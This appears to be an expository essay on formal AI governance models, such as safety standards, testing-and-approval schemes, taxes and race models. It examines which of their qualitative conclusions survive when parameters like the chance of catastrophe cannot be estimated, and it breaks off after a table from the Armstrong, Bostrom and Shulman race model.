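# Judging the predictions of AI governance models when their key parameters cannot be estimated

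## What AI governance models predict and which numbers they lack

A formal policy model is a mathematical description of how people, firms or governments would respond to a rule. In AI governance, economists and computer scientists use such models to compare safety standards, taxes, testing requirements and agreements to slow development. Most of the models contain quantities that nobody has measured, such as the chance that an advanced AI system causes a catastrophe, the cost of making a system safer, and the gain from reaching a new capability before a rival. Researchers disagree about how much weight to give a conclusion when such inputs are missing, and the answer depends largely on the kind of conclusion.

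AI governance models are already relevant to current policy. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) applied a model of competing AI laboratories to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six technology companies signed in September 2026. Gan concluded that the accord will not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much as before from speeding up. The paper also estimates that three racing laboratories would complete the last stretch of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. The 18 months is an assumption taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets another parameter so that the racing laboratories choose that speed. The 69-month figure depends on all the model's numerical inputs, unlike the conclusion about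 the accord, which depends mostly on the structure of the incentives.

### The parts of a model

*A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) describes nearly the simplest possible case, with two actors, a firm and a regulator. The firm tries to earn the highest return from what it chooses to build and sell, and the regulator tries to choose rules that limit harm without stopping innovation. Each actor's payoff, a number representing how well it does, depends on both actors' choices.

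Solving such a model means finding its equilibrium. If the actors move at the same time, this is usually a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor can gain by changing only its own choice. If one actor moves first, as a regulator does when it announces a standard, this is usually a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader works out how the follower would respond to each option and picks the one that turns out best for itself.

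Parameters are the numerical inputs to a model, such as a cost, a probability or a share of revenue. They usually appear as letters in the algebra until someone assigns them values. Structural assumptions are about the model's form, meaning who acts, in what order and with what kind of cost function.

A simple model can predict the direction of a change without values for its parameters. Suppose a firm chooses a level of safety $s$. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is $rs$, and each further step in safety costs more than the last, so the cost is $cs^2$. Profit, $rs - cs^2$, is highest at $s = r/(2c)$. Without knowing $r$ or $c$, we can still conclude that the product gets safer if customers come to value safety more, and less safe if safety work becomes more expensive. Economists call this kind of exercise, changing one input and looking at the effect on the outcome, comparative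 statics. Now suppose a regulator imposes a minimum standard $\theta$. It changes what the firm does only if $\theta$ is above $r/(2c)$, and we cannot determine from the algebra alone whether a particular standard is above that level.

### Three families of model

One family of models represents the chain of firms that make an AI product. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), a regulator announces minimum safety levels, a developer builds a general-purpose system, and a deployer adapts it for a particular use. The two firms agree beforehand how to split the revenue. A weak standard that binds only the deployer can make the final product less safe, because the developer can cut its own effort and leave the deployer to make up the difference. Other models in this family concern what a regulator can learn from tests. In *Incentive Aware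 AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026), the provider of an AI model pays an entry fee and chooses a licence whose payout depends on test results. A provider that expects to fail is therefore better off staying out of the market.

In race models, firms or states mainly choose how fast to go. Going faster improves their odds of winning a prize but adds to a danger that everyone shares. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady pace. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two states choose between a race and a moratorium. The parameters in these models include the size of the winner's advantage, the disaster rate and how much weight the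 players give the future.

A third family of models compares regulatory instruments: approval before release, mandatory testing, taxes, and liability for damage. This section looks closely at *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) because its main result is clear and the numbers needed to apply it are plainly missing.

### A worked case: testing, taxes and approval

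The model has one developer, $N$ households and two periods. Using the algorithm benefits a household but may harm it, for instance by manipulating it into bad decisions. Its use may also harm everyone else, for instance by polarising politics, and this external harm grows with the number of users. In the first period the developer can sell the algorithm to everybody or only to a limited group. Guerreiro and colleagues call the limited sale beta testing. The larger the group, the more likely the test is to reveal how harmful the algorithm is. In the second period the developer releases the algorithm widely or withdraws it.

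Write $v$ for what a user will pay after allowing for the expected harm to himself, and $h$ for the harm that one more user is expected to do to each person. Society gains from immediate release only if

$$h \le \frac{v}{N+1},$$

because the harm falls on all $N$ households and on the developer. The developer feels only its own portion, so it releases at once whenever $h \le v$, and it uses its own, more optimistic estimate of $h$. Suppose that $v$ is 10 and there are 999 households. Society's limit for $h$ is then 0.01 and the developer's is 10.

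The textbook remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a firm for the damage it does to others. If the developer and society expect the same amount of harm, a tax on the damage that actually occurs aligns the developer's choices exactly with society's. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases too readily. A tax on expected damage could correct for this optimism, but only if the regulator knew what the developer believed, and developers have a reason to feign pessimism because pessimists pay less. A single rate for all developers can at best suit the average developer.

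Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage procedure. The regulator first either allows immediate release or caps the size of the test, and after the results come in, it approves the algorithm or orders its withdrawal. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society and so wants to sell up to the cap, which means the regulator doesn't need to know anyone's beliefs. The procedure reaches the social optimum, even when limited liability shields the developer from large payments.

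The comparison is with taxes at a constant rate per licence. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax with a sudden jump, which confiscates the revenue of any developer who strays from the right choice, would do equally well. They also summarise their policy as intervening only when "uncertainty is high". In their model, the measure of uncertainty is by construction the same as the expected harm, so this is close to a rule that a regulator should intervene when it expects a lot of harm.

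And the regulator still needs numbers. When immediate release is unwise, the cap is

$$\mu_1 = \kappa\left[\frac{\alpha \Lambda N}{\kappa}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}},$$

or $\kappa$ if that is smaller. Here $\kappa$ is the number of test users that reveals the harm for certain, $\alpha$ describes how quickly smaller tests lose their power to reveal it, and $\Lambda$ is the expected benefit of the information divided by the cost of adding a test user. To calculate $\Lambda$ the regulator must already have a view on how harmful the algorithm may be. The proof establishes that the right cap, followed by conditional approval, does at least as well as any constant-rate tax. Whether the right cap is five hundred people or five million, it leaves open.

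### Why nobody can estimate the key parameters

The catastrophes that race models describe have not happened, so modellers have no observed frequency to use and assume a probability instead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes that a racing winner avoids catastrophe with probability 0.85. Gan borrows a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from the AI Futures Project and treats it as the top of a range whose lower case is 25 percent. Racing makes a catastrophe more likely than it would be under a common rule, and the assumed chance affects how much of that increase depends on the contest for commercial leadership. Removing the contest eliminates more than 90 percent of the increase in the 75 percent case, but only 69 percent in the 25 percent case. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, no strength of contest makes the laboratories race at the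 speed that Gan assumed.

More experience would only partly help, because nobody observes the counterfactual. The backfiring model depends on the unregulated safety level, which is how safe a product would be with no standard in force. Once a standard binds, nobody can measure that level because the unregulated product does not exist. Similarly, we can observe what happens with an agreement to slow down or without one, but not both.

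Secrecy is another obstacle. Trade secrets often keep model designs and training data from regulators, as Singh and colleagues point out, and regulators have to judge from a limited number of test results while the provider knows far more. Fudenberg and Koh add that a laboratory's internal systems may be more advanced than the ones it has released. Asking the firms does not solve the problem when their answers affect what they pay, as in the tax example. States in a race have similar reasons to withhold information.

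AI also changes while researchers collect data, so a compliance cost measured on one generation of systems may be a poor guide to the next. The International AI Safety Report uses the term "evidence dilemma" for this problem, in which capabilities advance rapidly but evidence about risks and remedies arrives slowly. According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, policymakers then face the unattractive option of acting quickly on limited evidence. The dilemma may partly explain why *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) found few attempts to quantify what proposed AI regulations would achieve.

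These obstacles affect some parameters more than others. Some values are recorded in contracts or company accounts, and a regulator with the power to demand documents could obtain them, but others are not recorded anywhere.

| Parameter | Model | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's share of revenue | Laufer and colleagues | Contracts between the firms |
| Cost of safety work or compliance | Laufer and colleagues | Company accounts, engineering records |
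| Value to a user, net of expected harm to himself | Guerreiro and colleagues | Prices and sales |
| Share of computing power spent on research | Gan | Laboratory records |
| Test size that reveals the harm | Guerreiro and colleagues | Past tests, for harms that show up quickly |
| Chance of a first catastrophe | Gan; Fudenberg and Koh | No existing record |

Even the measurable parameters take work to estimate. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem (2026)*, a simulation of the market for AI tests, bases five of its inputs on outside data, including the base rate of incidents and the reporting lag for private benchmarks. Where it lacks data, it records the value as a modelling choice and gives reasons. *The Inference Bottleneck (2026)*, a model of competition in AI markets, lists public sources for its data on each firm but warns readers to treat the magnitudes for single firms as illustrative, because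 the parameters in its equations must be inferred from the published figures.

### Four kinds of qualitative conclusion

Modellers who lack numbers tend to make qualitative claims about direction, existence, ranking or a threshold instead of numerical forecasts. These claims need less information than a forecast, though how much less varies.

Some claims about direction, meaning which way an outcome moves when something changes, need no parameter estimates. Fudenberg and Koh, for example, prove that faster progress in safety research never shrinks the set of conditions under which restraint, rather than racing, is an equilibrium. Other claims about direction depend on parameter values. In the model that Gan uses, slower research gives safety knowledge time to build up, but it also prolongs the time people live with a dangerous system. If all the danger came at a constant rate from systems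 already in use, and none from training new ones, delay would increase the total hazard.

An existence claim is the weaker claim that something can happen. Laufer and colleagues show that some safety standards reduce safety when placed on deployers alone, provided that the developer would have invested something in safety anyway and the deployer was making a profit. This refutes the belief that a safety standard can do no harm. But to tell whether the standard in a particular bill would reduce safety, a legislator would still need to know the costs and the revenue split.

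Rankings compare policies. For example, Guerreiro and colleagues show that testing with conditional approval is better than a constant-rate tax. They need no parameter values to do so because the approval procedure reaches the optimum. When two policies both fall short of the optimum, which one is better will often depend on the parameters.

Claims about thresholds depend most on numbers. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard, or disaster rate, is low, both racing and restraint are possible when it is intermediate, and only restraint survives when it is high. They prove that these regions exist, but the boundaries depend on the speed of safety progress and on how profits respond to capability. Which region the industry is in also depends on the disaster rate, which nobody knows. We can therefore learn something from the result about how risk affects incentives,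 but almost nothing about the industry's present situation.

Occasionally, a model's prediction does not depend on the parameter that cannot be estimated. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* considers a race in which a catastrophe causes every player the same loss. The loss enters each player's payoff identically and cancels from the condition that determines when they deploy, so its size deters no one. This result depends on the assumption that the losses are equal.

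### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Analysts face risk when they know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, as an insurer with a million drivers knows the accident rate but not who will crash. They face uncertainty when they can list the outcomes but have no reliable probabilities for them, as when a company launches a new kind of product. Under deep uncertainty, they do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models (2025)*, which deals with combined models of the climate and the economy, uses the term where analysts cannot assign a particular probability distribution across models, scenarios or parameter values. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance (2025)* argues that AI regulators face both deep uncertainty and an "ongoing information deficit".

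Many AI governance models formally deal only with risk, meaning that the people in them assign definite probabilities to outcomes. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, society and the developer disagree about the harm from AI, but each has definite expectations about it. A real regulator would first have to determine what society's expectations are.

Judging a model also requires separating parameter uncertainty from structural uncertainty. With parameter uncertainty, the equations are right but some parameter values are unknown, so an analyst can try a range of values. Structural uncertainty is doubt about the equations themselves, and trying different values does not reduce it.

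The testing model is an especially good illustration because an earlier version led to a different recommendation. That version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), also called *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assumed that the developer chooses how novel to make the algorithm, that novelty increases the uncertainty about harm, and that developer and society have the same expectations. Approval alone fell short of the optimum because developers still had a reason to create algorithms that were too risky. Compulsory testing combined with liability came close to the optimum, even when liability was limited. In the 2025 version, the developer no longer chooses novelty and its beliefs differ from society's. Under these assumptions, testing with approval succeeds where liability fails. The recommendation changed with the assumptions about what the developer decides and believes, so better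 data on prices or test sizes would not have reconciled the two versions. Neither version exactly fits a developer that chooses its level of novelty and is also more optimistic than its regulator, a case that does not seem far-fetched.

Han and colleagues observe that race models largely assume the winner takes everything, although several AI systems may well coexist in the market. They also observe that these models leave out users, whose trust or distrust could affect how fast firms move.

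### Six positions

Researchers have responded to these gaps in at least six ways. Some theorists prove that a conclusion holds for every value a parameter could take, so they do not need to know the true one. Researchers more worried about model structure compare models built on different assumptions and keep the conclusions that recur. Others use the data and a few assumptions they are willing to defend to bound the range of possible answers. Bayesians put a probability distribution on the unknown quantity, based on expert judgement if they have nothing better, and calculate with that. Practitioners of robust decision making simulate candidate policies in many possible futures to find out where each one fails. Some critics decline to rely on the models at all, because they think a policy needs better support than equations with invented numbers.

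## Results proved for every parameter value

Once a theorist has proved a conclusion for every parameter value, most obstacles to measurement no longer matter. The conclusion stays the same even if laboratories keep their costs secret or the technology changes. Two people who disagree about the cost of safety work must still agree on the conclusion if they both accept the model's assumptions. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which assumption is wrong, and arguing about that is usually more productive than arguing about two invented numbers.

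This position is strongest for claims about direction, where economists have worked out fairly exactly how much a modeller can prove without magnitudes.

### Directions without magnitudes

In the earlier example, a firm with profit $rs - cs^2$ chose more safety when customers paid more for it. The result looks as if it depends on the cost being a square, but it doesn't. Let the cost be any function $C(s)$. Suppose the firm chooses $s$ when customers pay $r$ per unit of safety, and $s'$ when they pay a higher amount, $r'$. Each choice must be at least as profitable as the other at the price for which the firm made it:

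$$rs - C(s) \ge rs' - C(s'), \qquad r's' - C(s') \ge r's - C(s).$$

Adding the two inequalities eliminates the costs and leaves $(r'-r)(s'-s) \ge 0$. Since $r'$ is larger than $r$, $s'$ cannot be smaller than $s$. The argument still works if the cost jumps at certain levels or if the firm is choosing among three ready-made safety packages.

Paul Milgrom and Chris Shannon (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, worked out how far this reasoning extends. Their central condition, single crossing, is that if a higher action is at least as good as a lower one at some value of an input, it remains so when the input increases. If this condition holds, a single decision-maker choosing how much of something to do never chooses less when the input is higher. Loosely, if the input raises the return to the action, the action does not fall, however large or small the return is.

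By a similar argument, a firm acting alone will not make its product less safe in response to a minimum standard, whatever its costs, as long as the firm stays in the market. A firm that already exceeds the standard can keep its old choice, which is still its best, and a firm that falls short has to make its product safer.

In *Comparing Optima* (1994), Milgrom asked which of a model's simplifying assumptions its conclusions depend on. In the example above, the conclusion depends on the assumption that a higher $r$ raises the reward for each extra unit of safety, while the squared cost is only a convenience. The same question is worth asking of any theorem about AI regulation, since modellers choose many of their assumptions to keep the algebra short.

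### Two firms and one standard

With two firms, a standard can reduce safety. The model in which Laufer and colleagues showed this first circulated in March 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in July 2026. In its simplest version, safety is the only thing the firms choose. The developer brings the system to safety level $s_0$, and the deployer then raises it to $s_1$. The product earns $rs_1$, of which the developer receives a share $\delta$ and the deployer the rest. Their profits are

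$$U_{\text{developer}} = \delta r s_1 - c_0 s_0^2, \qquad U_{\text{deployer}} = (1-\delta) r s_1 - c_1 (s_1 - s_0)^2.$$

Here $c_0$ and $c_1$ set the cost of safety work for each firm. Either firm can leave, in which case both earn nothing. The regulator makes only the deployer responsible for ensuring that the final product reaches at least $\theta$. The penalties are strict enough that the deployer either complies or leaves.

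We can solve the model by backward induction, which means starting with the firm that moves last. Without a standard, the deployer adds $(1-\delta)r/(2c_1)$ to whatever safety it receives, because beyond that point more safety costs it more than it earns. The developer anticipates this and chooses $\delta r/(2c_0)$. The unregulated safety level is the sum of the two contributions:

$$s^A = \frac{\delta r}{2c_0} + \frac{(1-\delta)r}{2c_1}.$$

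When $c_0$, $c_1$ and $r$ all equal 1, the unregulated level is 0.5 for every $\delta$. If the firms split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25 and earns 0.1875.

Suppose the regulator sets a standard of 0.4, which the product already exceeds. Without the rule, if the developer did no safety work, the deployer would still add only 0.25, and the developer would earn just 0.125. With the rule, the deployer would have to reach 0.4 by itself or leave, and it would stay because it would earn $0.2 - 0.16 = 0.04$. The developer would then get half of 0.4, or 0.2, without investing. That is more than the 0.1875 it earns by investing, so it stops. The developer withdraws 0.25 of safety and the deployer adds only 0.15, so the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

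A standard of 0.3 would have changed nothing, because the same move would have earned the developer only 0.15. The developer is indifferent at a standard of 0.375.

Monotone comparative statics shows how each firm responds to a higher safety standard, but not the combined effect. While the standard binds the deployer, extra safety from the developer saves the deployer some work without making the final product any safer, so it earns the developer nothing. A higher standard therefore lowers the developer's return to safety work and never leads it to do more, unless the deployer would otherwise leave. The deployer does more. Both results hold for all parameter values, but the responses go in opposite directions, and determining which is larger requires numerical values for the parameters.

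### The theorem

Laufer and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.1 that the developer's response can always be larger than the deployer's. For any positive $r$, $c_0$ and $c_1$, and any $\delta$ strictly between 0 and 1, some standard below the unregulated safety level makes the product less safe when it applies only to the deployer.

If the standard is a tiny amount $\epsilon$ below the unregulated level and the developer lets the product fall to it, the developer loses revenue of $\delta r \epsilon$, which shrinks to zero as $\epsilon$ does. Its saving does not shrink to zero, because the deployer was making a profit before the rule, and the developer can push work onto the deployer until either that profit or the developer's own effort reaches zero. For a small enough $\epsilon$, the saving therefore exceeds the loss. Backfiring requires some investment by the developer and some profit for the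 deployer, and both conditions hold here whenever $\delta$ is strictly between 0 and 1.

The answer to Milgrom's question is fairly encouraging here. Laufer and colleagues prove the theorem for squared costs and expect almost the same proof to work for higher powers. They leave more general convex costs, where each further step adds at least as much cost as the one before, to future work. But when safety is the only attribute and revenue is proportional to it, the argument above doesn't rely on costs being squared, so it works for any continuous convex costs, provided that the same two conditions hold.

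The theorem depends much more heavily on the assumption that a unit of safety is the same whoever supplies it. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, an essay in Fast Company Middle East explaining the research, Laufer gives the example of software that summarises doctors' notes, where the company adapting a model for clinics cannot easily find the vulnerabilities it inherited. If so, that company may be unable to replace the safety work the developer leaves out, and a developer that cuts its effort could lose more revenue than the theoretical model allows for. Proving the theorem for every $\delta$ does not show that its conclusion holds if this structural assumption is wrong.

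### Where the band lies and how wide it is

The proof shows that for each revenue split $\delta$, some standard backfires. The theorem's wording could suggest the stronger claim that one standard backfires for every split. With $c_0 = c_1 = r = 1$, a standard of 0.45 reduces safety if the firms share revenue equally and has no effect if the developer receives a tenth of it. No single standard backfires for every $\delta$. The difference matters because a legislator has to choose the standard without knowing the split.

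To find the lower edge of the backfiring band, compare the developer's two options. If it does nothing and the deployer complies, it earns $\delta r\theta$. If it carries on as before, it earns $\delta r s^A - \delta^2 r^2/(4c_0)$. Doing nothing is better when

$$\theta > s^A - \frac{\delta r}{4c_0}.$$

Dividing by $s^A$ and writing $\kappa = c_0/c_1$ for the ratio of the two firms' costs gives the lower edge as a fraction of the unregulated level:

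$$\frac{\theta_{\min}}{s^A} = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\delta}{\delta + (1-\delta)\kappa}.$$

The last fraction is the share of the unregulated safety level that the developer supplies, and the band of standards that backfire is half as wide as that share. If the developer would supply 40 percent of the safety without regulation, deployer-only standards between 80 and 100 percent of the unregulated level backfire.

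The formula is valid while $\delta/(1-\delta)$ is at most $2\kappa$, or equivalently, while the developer supplies no more than two-thirds of the safety. Beyond that point, the deployer would make a loss if it met a standard at the lower edge by itself, so the developer has to keep investing a little. The edge then solves a fourth-degree equation, which is easier to do numerically. The last two rows of this table come from that equation, with $c_0 = c_1 = r = 1$ throughout.

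| Developer's revenue share $\delta$ | Backfiring band | Largest fall in safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.475 to 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.375 to 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.29 to 0.5 | 42% |
| 0.99 | 0.33 to 0.5 | 35% |

Over most of the range, the band is wider when the developer's share is larger, as Laufer and colleagues report, but it narrows again as $\delta$ approaches 1, because a deployer with almost no revenue cannot afford to take on much work. It is widest when the developer supplies about nine-tenths of the safety. Measured against the unregulated level, the band's width depends only on the part the developer supplies, so the maximum of about 42 percent applies to all values of $r$, $c_0$, $c_1$ and $\delta$. With squared costs, then, a deployer-only standard can never reduce the safety of a product on the market by more than about 42 percent, and this limit holds without estimates of any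 of those parameters.

But that limit is too loose to help with a particular bill. If the firms share revenue equally but safety work costs the developer three times as much as the deployer, the band starts at 87.5 percent of the unregulated level instead of 75 percent. The unregulated level also depends on revenue and both costs. Even a regulator who knew $\delta$ and $\kappa$ could work out only the fraction of the unregulated level at which the dangerous band starts, not whether a standard of 0.4 is above or below that point.

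The rule may also change the revenue split. In one example, Laufer and colleagues let the firms bargain after the regulator announces a standard of 0.49 for the deployer, and assume they choose the split that maximises their combined profit. The developer's share rises from 50 percent to about 88 percent, the deployer's profit falls to zero, and safety drops from 0.5 to 0.49. Contracts signed before a law is announced might therefore be a poor guide to $\delta$ afterwards.

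### Adding performance

A real AI company also spends money on making its product more capable. The June 2025 version of the paper by Laufer and colleagues includes performance as a second attribute, and here the theorem needs a condition. Write $r_p$ and $r_s$ for the revenue from a unit of performance and of safety, $c_{pp}$ and $c_{ss}$ for a firm's cost of each, and $c_{ps}$ for the degree to which work on one makes the other more expensive. Backfiring is guaranteed to be possible if, for both firms,

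$$c_{ps} < \min\left(\sqrt{c_{pp}c_{ss}},\; \frac{c_{pp}r_s}{r_p},\; \frac{c_{ss}r_p}{r_s}\right).$$

The condition always holds when safety work lowers the cost of performance or leaves it unchanged. It fails when safety and performance work interfere so strongly that a firm would rather invest in only one of them. If both firms would invest only in performance, the unregulated safety level is zero, so no standard can lower it.

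The result therefore holds only for values that satisfy an inequality, and the inequality contains costs and revenues that nobody has measured. The missing measurements matter less because the condition guarantees that both firms would put some effort into safety and some into performance without regulation. An observer could look for signs of that behaviour before any standard took effect, without estimating any costs. In general, a condition on unknown parameters is easier to use if it corresponds to behaviour people can see.

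Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 games on a computer, combining 507 pairs of standards (one standard for each firm) with 98 values of the developer's revenue share between 0.01 and 0.99. They then found the split the firms would agree on under three bargaining rules, which maximised the sum of the two profits, their product, or the smaller profit. Under each rule, at least one pair of standards reduced safety.

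This test is narrower than the number of games suggests. Every game in the grid set all costs and revenues to 1 and had no interaction between safety and performance, so $\kappa$ was always 1. The regulator chooses the standards, so $\delta$ was the only unknown parameter that varied. The grid is good evidence that bargaining over revenue does not remove the backfiring effect, but it does not show how the band moves when one firm's safety work costs less than the other's. A further set of runs, in the March 2025 version, did vary the interaction between safety and performance.

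### Standards on both firms

The paper's second main result is about how standards can help firms. Each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only part of the extra revenue, so both do less than would be best for them jointly. Each would gain if both did more, but neither can trust the other to follow through. A regulator can solve this problem by requiring both to do more.

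Laufer and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.2 that, whatever the parameter values, some safety standards raise both firms' profits. Suppose the regulator requires the developer to provide $\epsilon$ more safety than it would have without regulation, and requires the final product to be $2\epsilon$ safer than the unregulated level. The developer's profit changes by $\delta r\epsilon - c_0\epsilon^2$ and the deployer's by $(1-\delta)r\epsilon - c_1\epsilon^2$. Both changes are positive when $\epsilon$ is small enough, because $\epsilon^2$ shrinks faster than $\epsilon$. In the example with an equal split and all other parameters at 1, standards of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the final product double the level of safety and raise each firm's profit from 0.1875 to 0.25.

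The theorem has the same limitation as the first one. The developer starts to lose money once $\epsilon$ exceeds $\delta r/c_0$, and the deployer once it exceeds $(1-\delta)r/c_1$. If the developer receives a tenth of the revenue in the example, a standard more than 0.1 above its unregulated contribution leaves it worse off than no rule. To use the result, a regulator would have to know what the developer would contribute without regulation, which is even harder to observe than the safety of the finished product.

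In the version with performance, the guarantee also requires that safety and performance do not support each other too strongly. If they do, the market may already reward joint investment so well that forcing both firms to do more reduces their profits. Laufer and colleagues note that regulation could still raise safety then, but the firms might no longer welcome it.

### The headlines and the theorem

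The July 2026 publication attracted press coverage, some of which presented an existence result as a general rule. Yildirim (2026), in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, covered the paper for the technology site Gizmodo. Taken literally, the headline is false in the model. When revenue is split equally and costs are equal, deployer-only standards have no effect across three-quarters of the range below the unregulated level. That share rises to 95 percent if the developer receives a tenth of the revenue. A weak standard on the developer alone does not backfire. The article makes a more careful claim than its headline, saying that weak rules "may" backfire and explaining that the problem lies in regulating only the downstream companies.

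PYMNTS's headline, *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* (2026), is closer to the theorem because it includes the word "can", but it also omits the condition that the rules apply to deployers.

The model only partly supports Yildirim's further conclusion that true safety requires strict regulation that targets the developers of AI models. Any deployer-only standard above the unregulated level makes the product safer, as long as the firms still find it worth selling. In the example with an equal split, a deployer-only standard of 1 and the pair of standards both produce a product with safety 1. The developer earns about 0.41 and the deployer nothing under the deployer-only standard, while each earns 0.25 under the pair. The case for regulating both firms therefore rests at least as much on their profits as on safety. The model also has no term for harm to the public, so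 it cannot determine how strict a standard society should want.

Laufer acknowledges some of these limits in Fast Company Middle East, where he writes that the model is "not a measure of any existing law" and does not help policymakers choose between liability, audits, taxes and other instruments. He also defines a weak standard as one at or below the safety level that firms would have reached without regulation, so nobody can tell from the text of a bill alone whether its standard is weak. The same standard could be weak for one industry and strict for another.

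## Agreement among different models

A result proved for every parameter value still depends on the model's structural assumptions. A modeller who doubts those assumptions can check whether the same conclusion follows from models with different ones. Philosophers of science call this robustness analysis. Its supporters think a conclusion deserves more belief when it follows from several models whose false assumptions differ. Critics answer that models with different false assumptions can still lead to the same false conclusion.

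### Independent lies

The ecologist Richard Levins argued for robustness in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Any ecological model simple enough to solve leaves out or distorts a great deal, so a biologist can't easily tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins suggested studying the same problem with several models that share a biological idea but simplify it differently. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies", he wrote. He tried this on the claim that species in uncertain environments evolve to tolerate a broad range of conditions, using a geometric model, a model based on the calculus of variations and a genetic model. All three supported the claim.

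Michael Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2006) made the procedure more exact. The analyst looks for a result that many models share, and then for their common core, the structure that produces the result in each model. Weisberg's main example comes from models of predators and prey. In these models, a pesticide that kills both species indiscriminately leaves the prey more abundant relative to the predators, even when modellers add, for example, a limit on how many prey the habitat can feed. The common core is that the predators live off the prey and keep their numbers down. The analysis therefore shows only that if one species preys on another in this way and nothing else interferes, a general pesticide raises the proportion of prey. A fruit grower would still have to find out whether the insects in the orchard meet those conditions.

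Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, argued that economists routinely do robustness analysis without calling it that. Some assumptions in an economic model describe the mechanism that interests the modeller, while others only make the mathematics solvable. When economists derive an old result again with a different demand function or a different transport cost, they are checking that it does not depend on the second kind of assumption. The squared cost in the backfiring model is an assumption of that kind.

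### What agreement cannot prove

In a critical assessment of Levins's article, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober (1993) objected to treating agreement among models as evidence of truth. If we knew that one of several models was true, anything they all implied would have to be true. But modellers usually know that every model is false, and what false models have in common implies nothing about the world. The models may also agree only because they share an assumption, in which case their agreement does not count as several independent pieces of evidence.

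Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova (2011) argued the second point in *Buyer Beware*. Modellers rarely replace every idealisation, and those that remain in every version of a model could be responsible for the result. They accept that comparing models helps researchers discover what might cause what, but argue that only observation or experiment can confirm anything about the world.

Jonah Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, gave a reply that doesn't require the models to be independent. When several tests have produced the same result and there are two explanations for it, a further test is useful if it would probably have come out differently had the rival explanation been correct. When the botanist Robert Brown saw particles from pollen jiggling in water, one explanation was that they were alive. Testing another plant's pollen would have done little to check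 this explanation. He tried powdered minerals, which are not alive, and they jiggled too.

When a theoretical result is attributed to a proposed mechanism, the rival explanation is usually that some particular assumption produced it. Getting the same result from a new model is evidence against that explanation if the new model drops the assumption and keeps the mechanism. A near copy of the old model with one well-chosen change is therefore more informative than an unrelated model that differs in twenty ways, because if the result disappears, we know which change removed it.

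Schupbach's test doesn't fully answer Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's objection. It can show that a result does not depend on a given assumption, but someone still has to check whether the remaining assumptions describe real laboratories. It does provide a way to compare a group of models without simply counting how many agree. AI race models are a good group to try it on because there are now many of them and their results differ.

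### Racing to the precipice

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016). In the model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Team $i$ has a random capability $x_i$ between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s_i$ between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest $x_i - s_i$ wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 for a safe win, 0 after a disaster and $1-e$ if a rival wins safely. The parameter $e$ is enmity, and at $e = 1$ a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

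Take first the case where no team knows any capability, not even its own. All teams then choose the same safety level $s$. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\epsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $es$ more to it than losing. The cut costs it $\epsilon$ whenever it wins, which happens with probability $1/n$. The gain and the cost balance at

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

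or at full safety if this is more than 1. Safety falls with more teams or more enmity. It rises with $\mu$, because when capabilities differ widely, cutting corners decides fewer races.

If every team knows all the capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by $\Delta$, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below $s - \Delta$, where $s$ is the leader's. It would rather do that than lose if $s - \Delta$ is larger than $(1-e)s$. To stay ahead, the leader must therefore keep its safety level at or below $\Delta/e$, so a closer race is more dangerous. In the intermediate case, where each team knows only its own capability $x$, it chooses $x/(1+(n-1)e)$, again up to a limit of 1.

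These formulas give the following chances of disaster with two teams, assuming a leader who knows the gap is as careful as it can be without losing its lead.

| Range of capability $\mu$ | Enmity $e$ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

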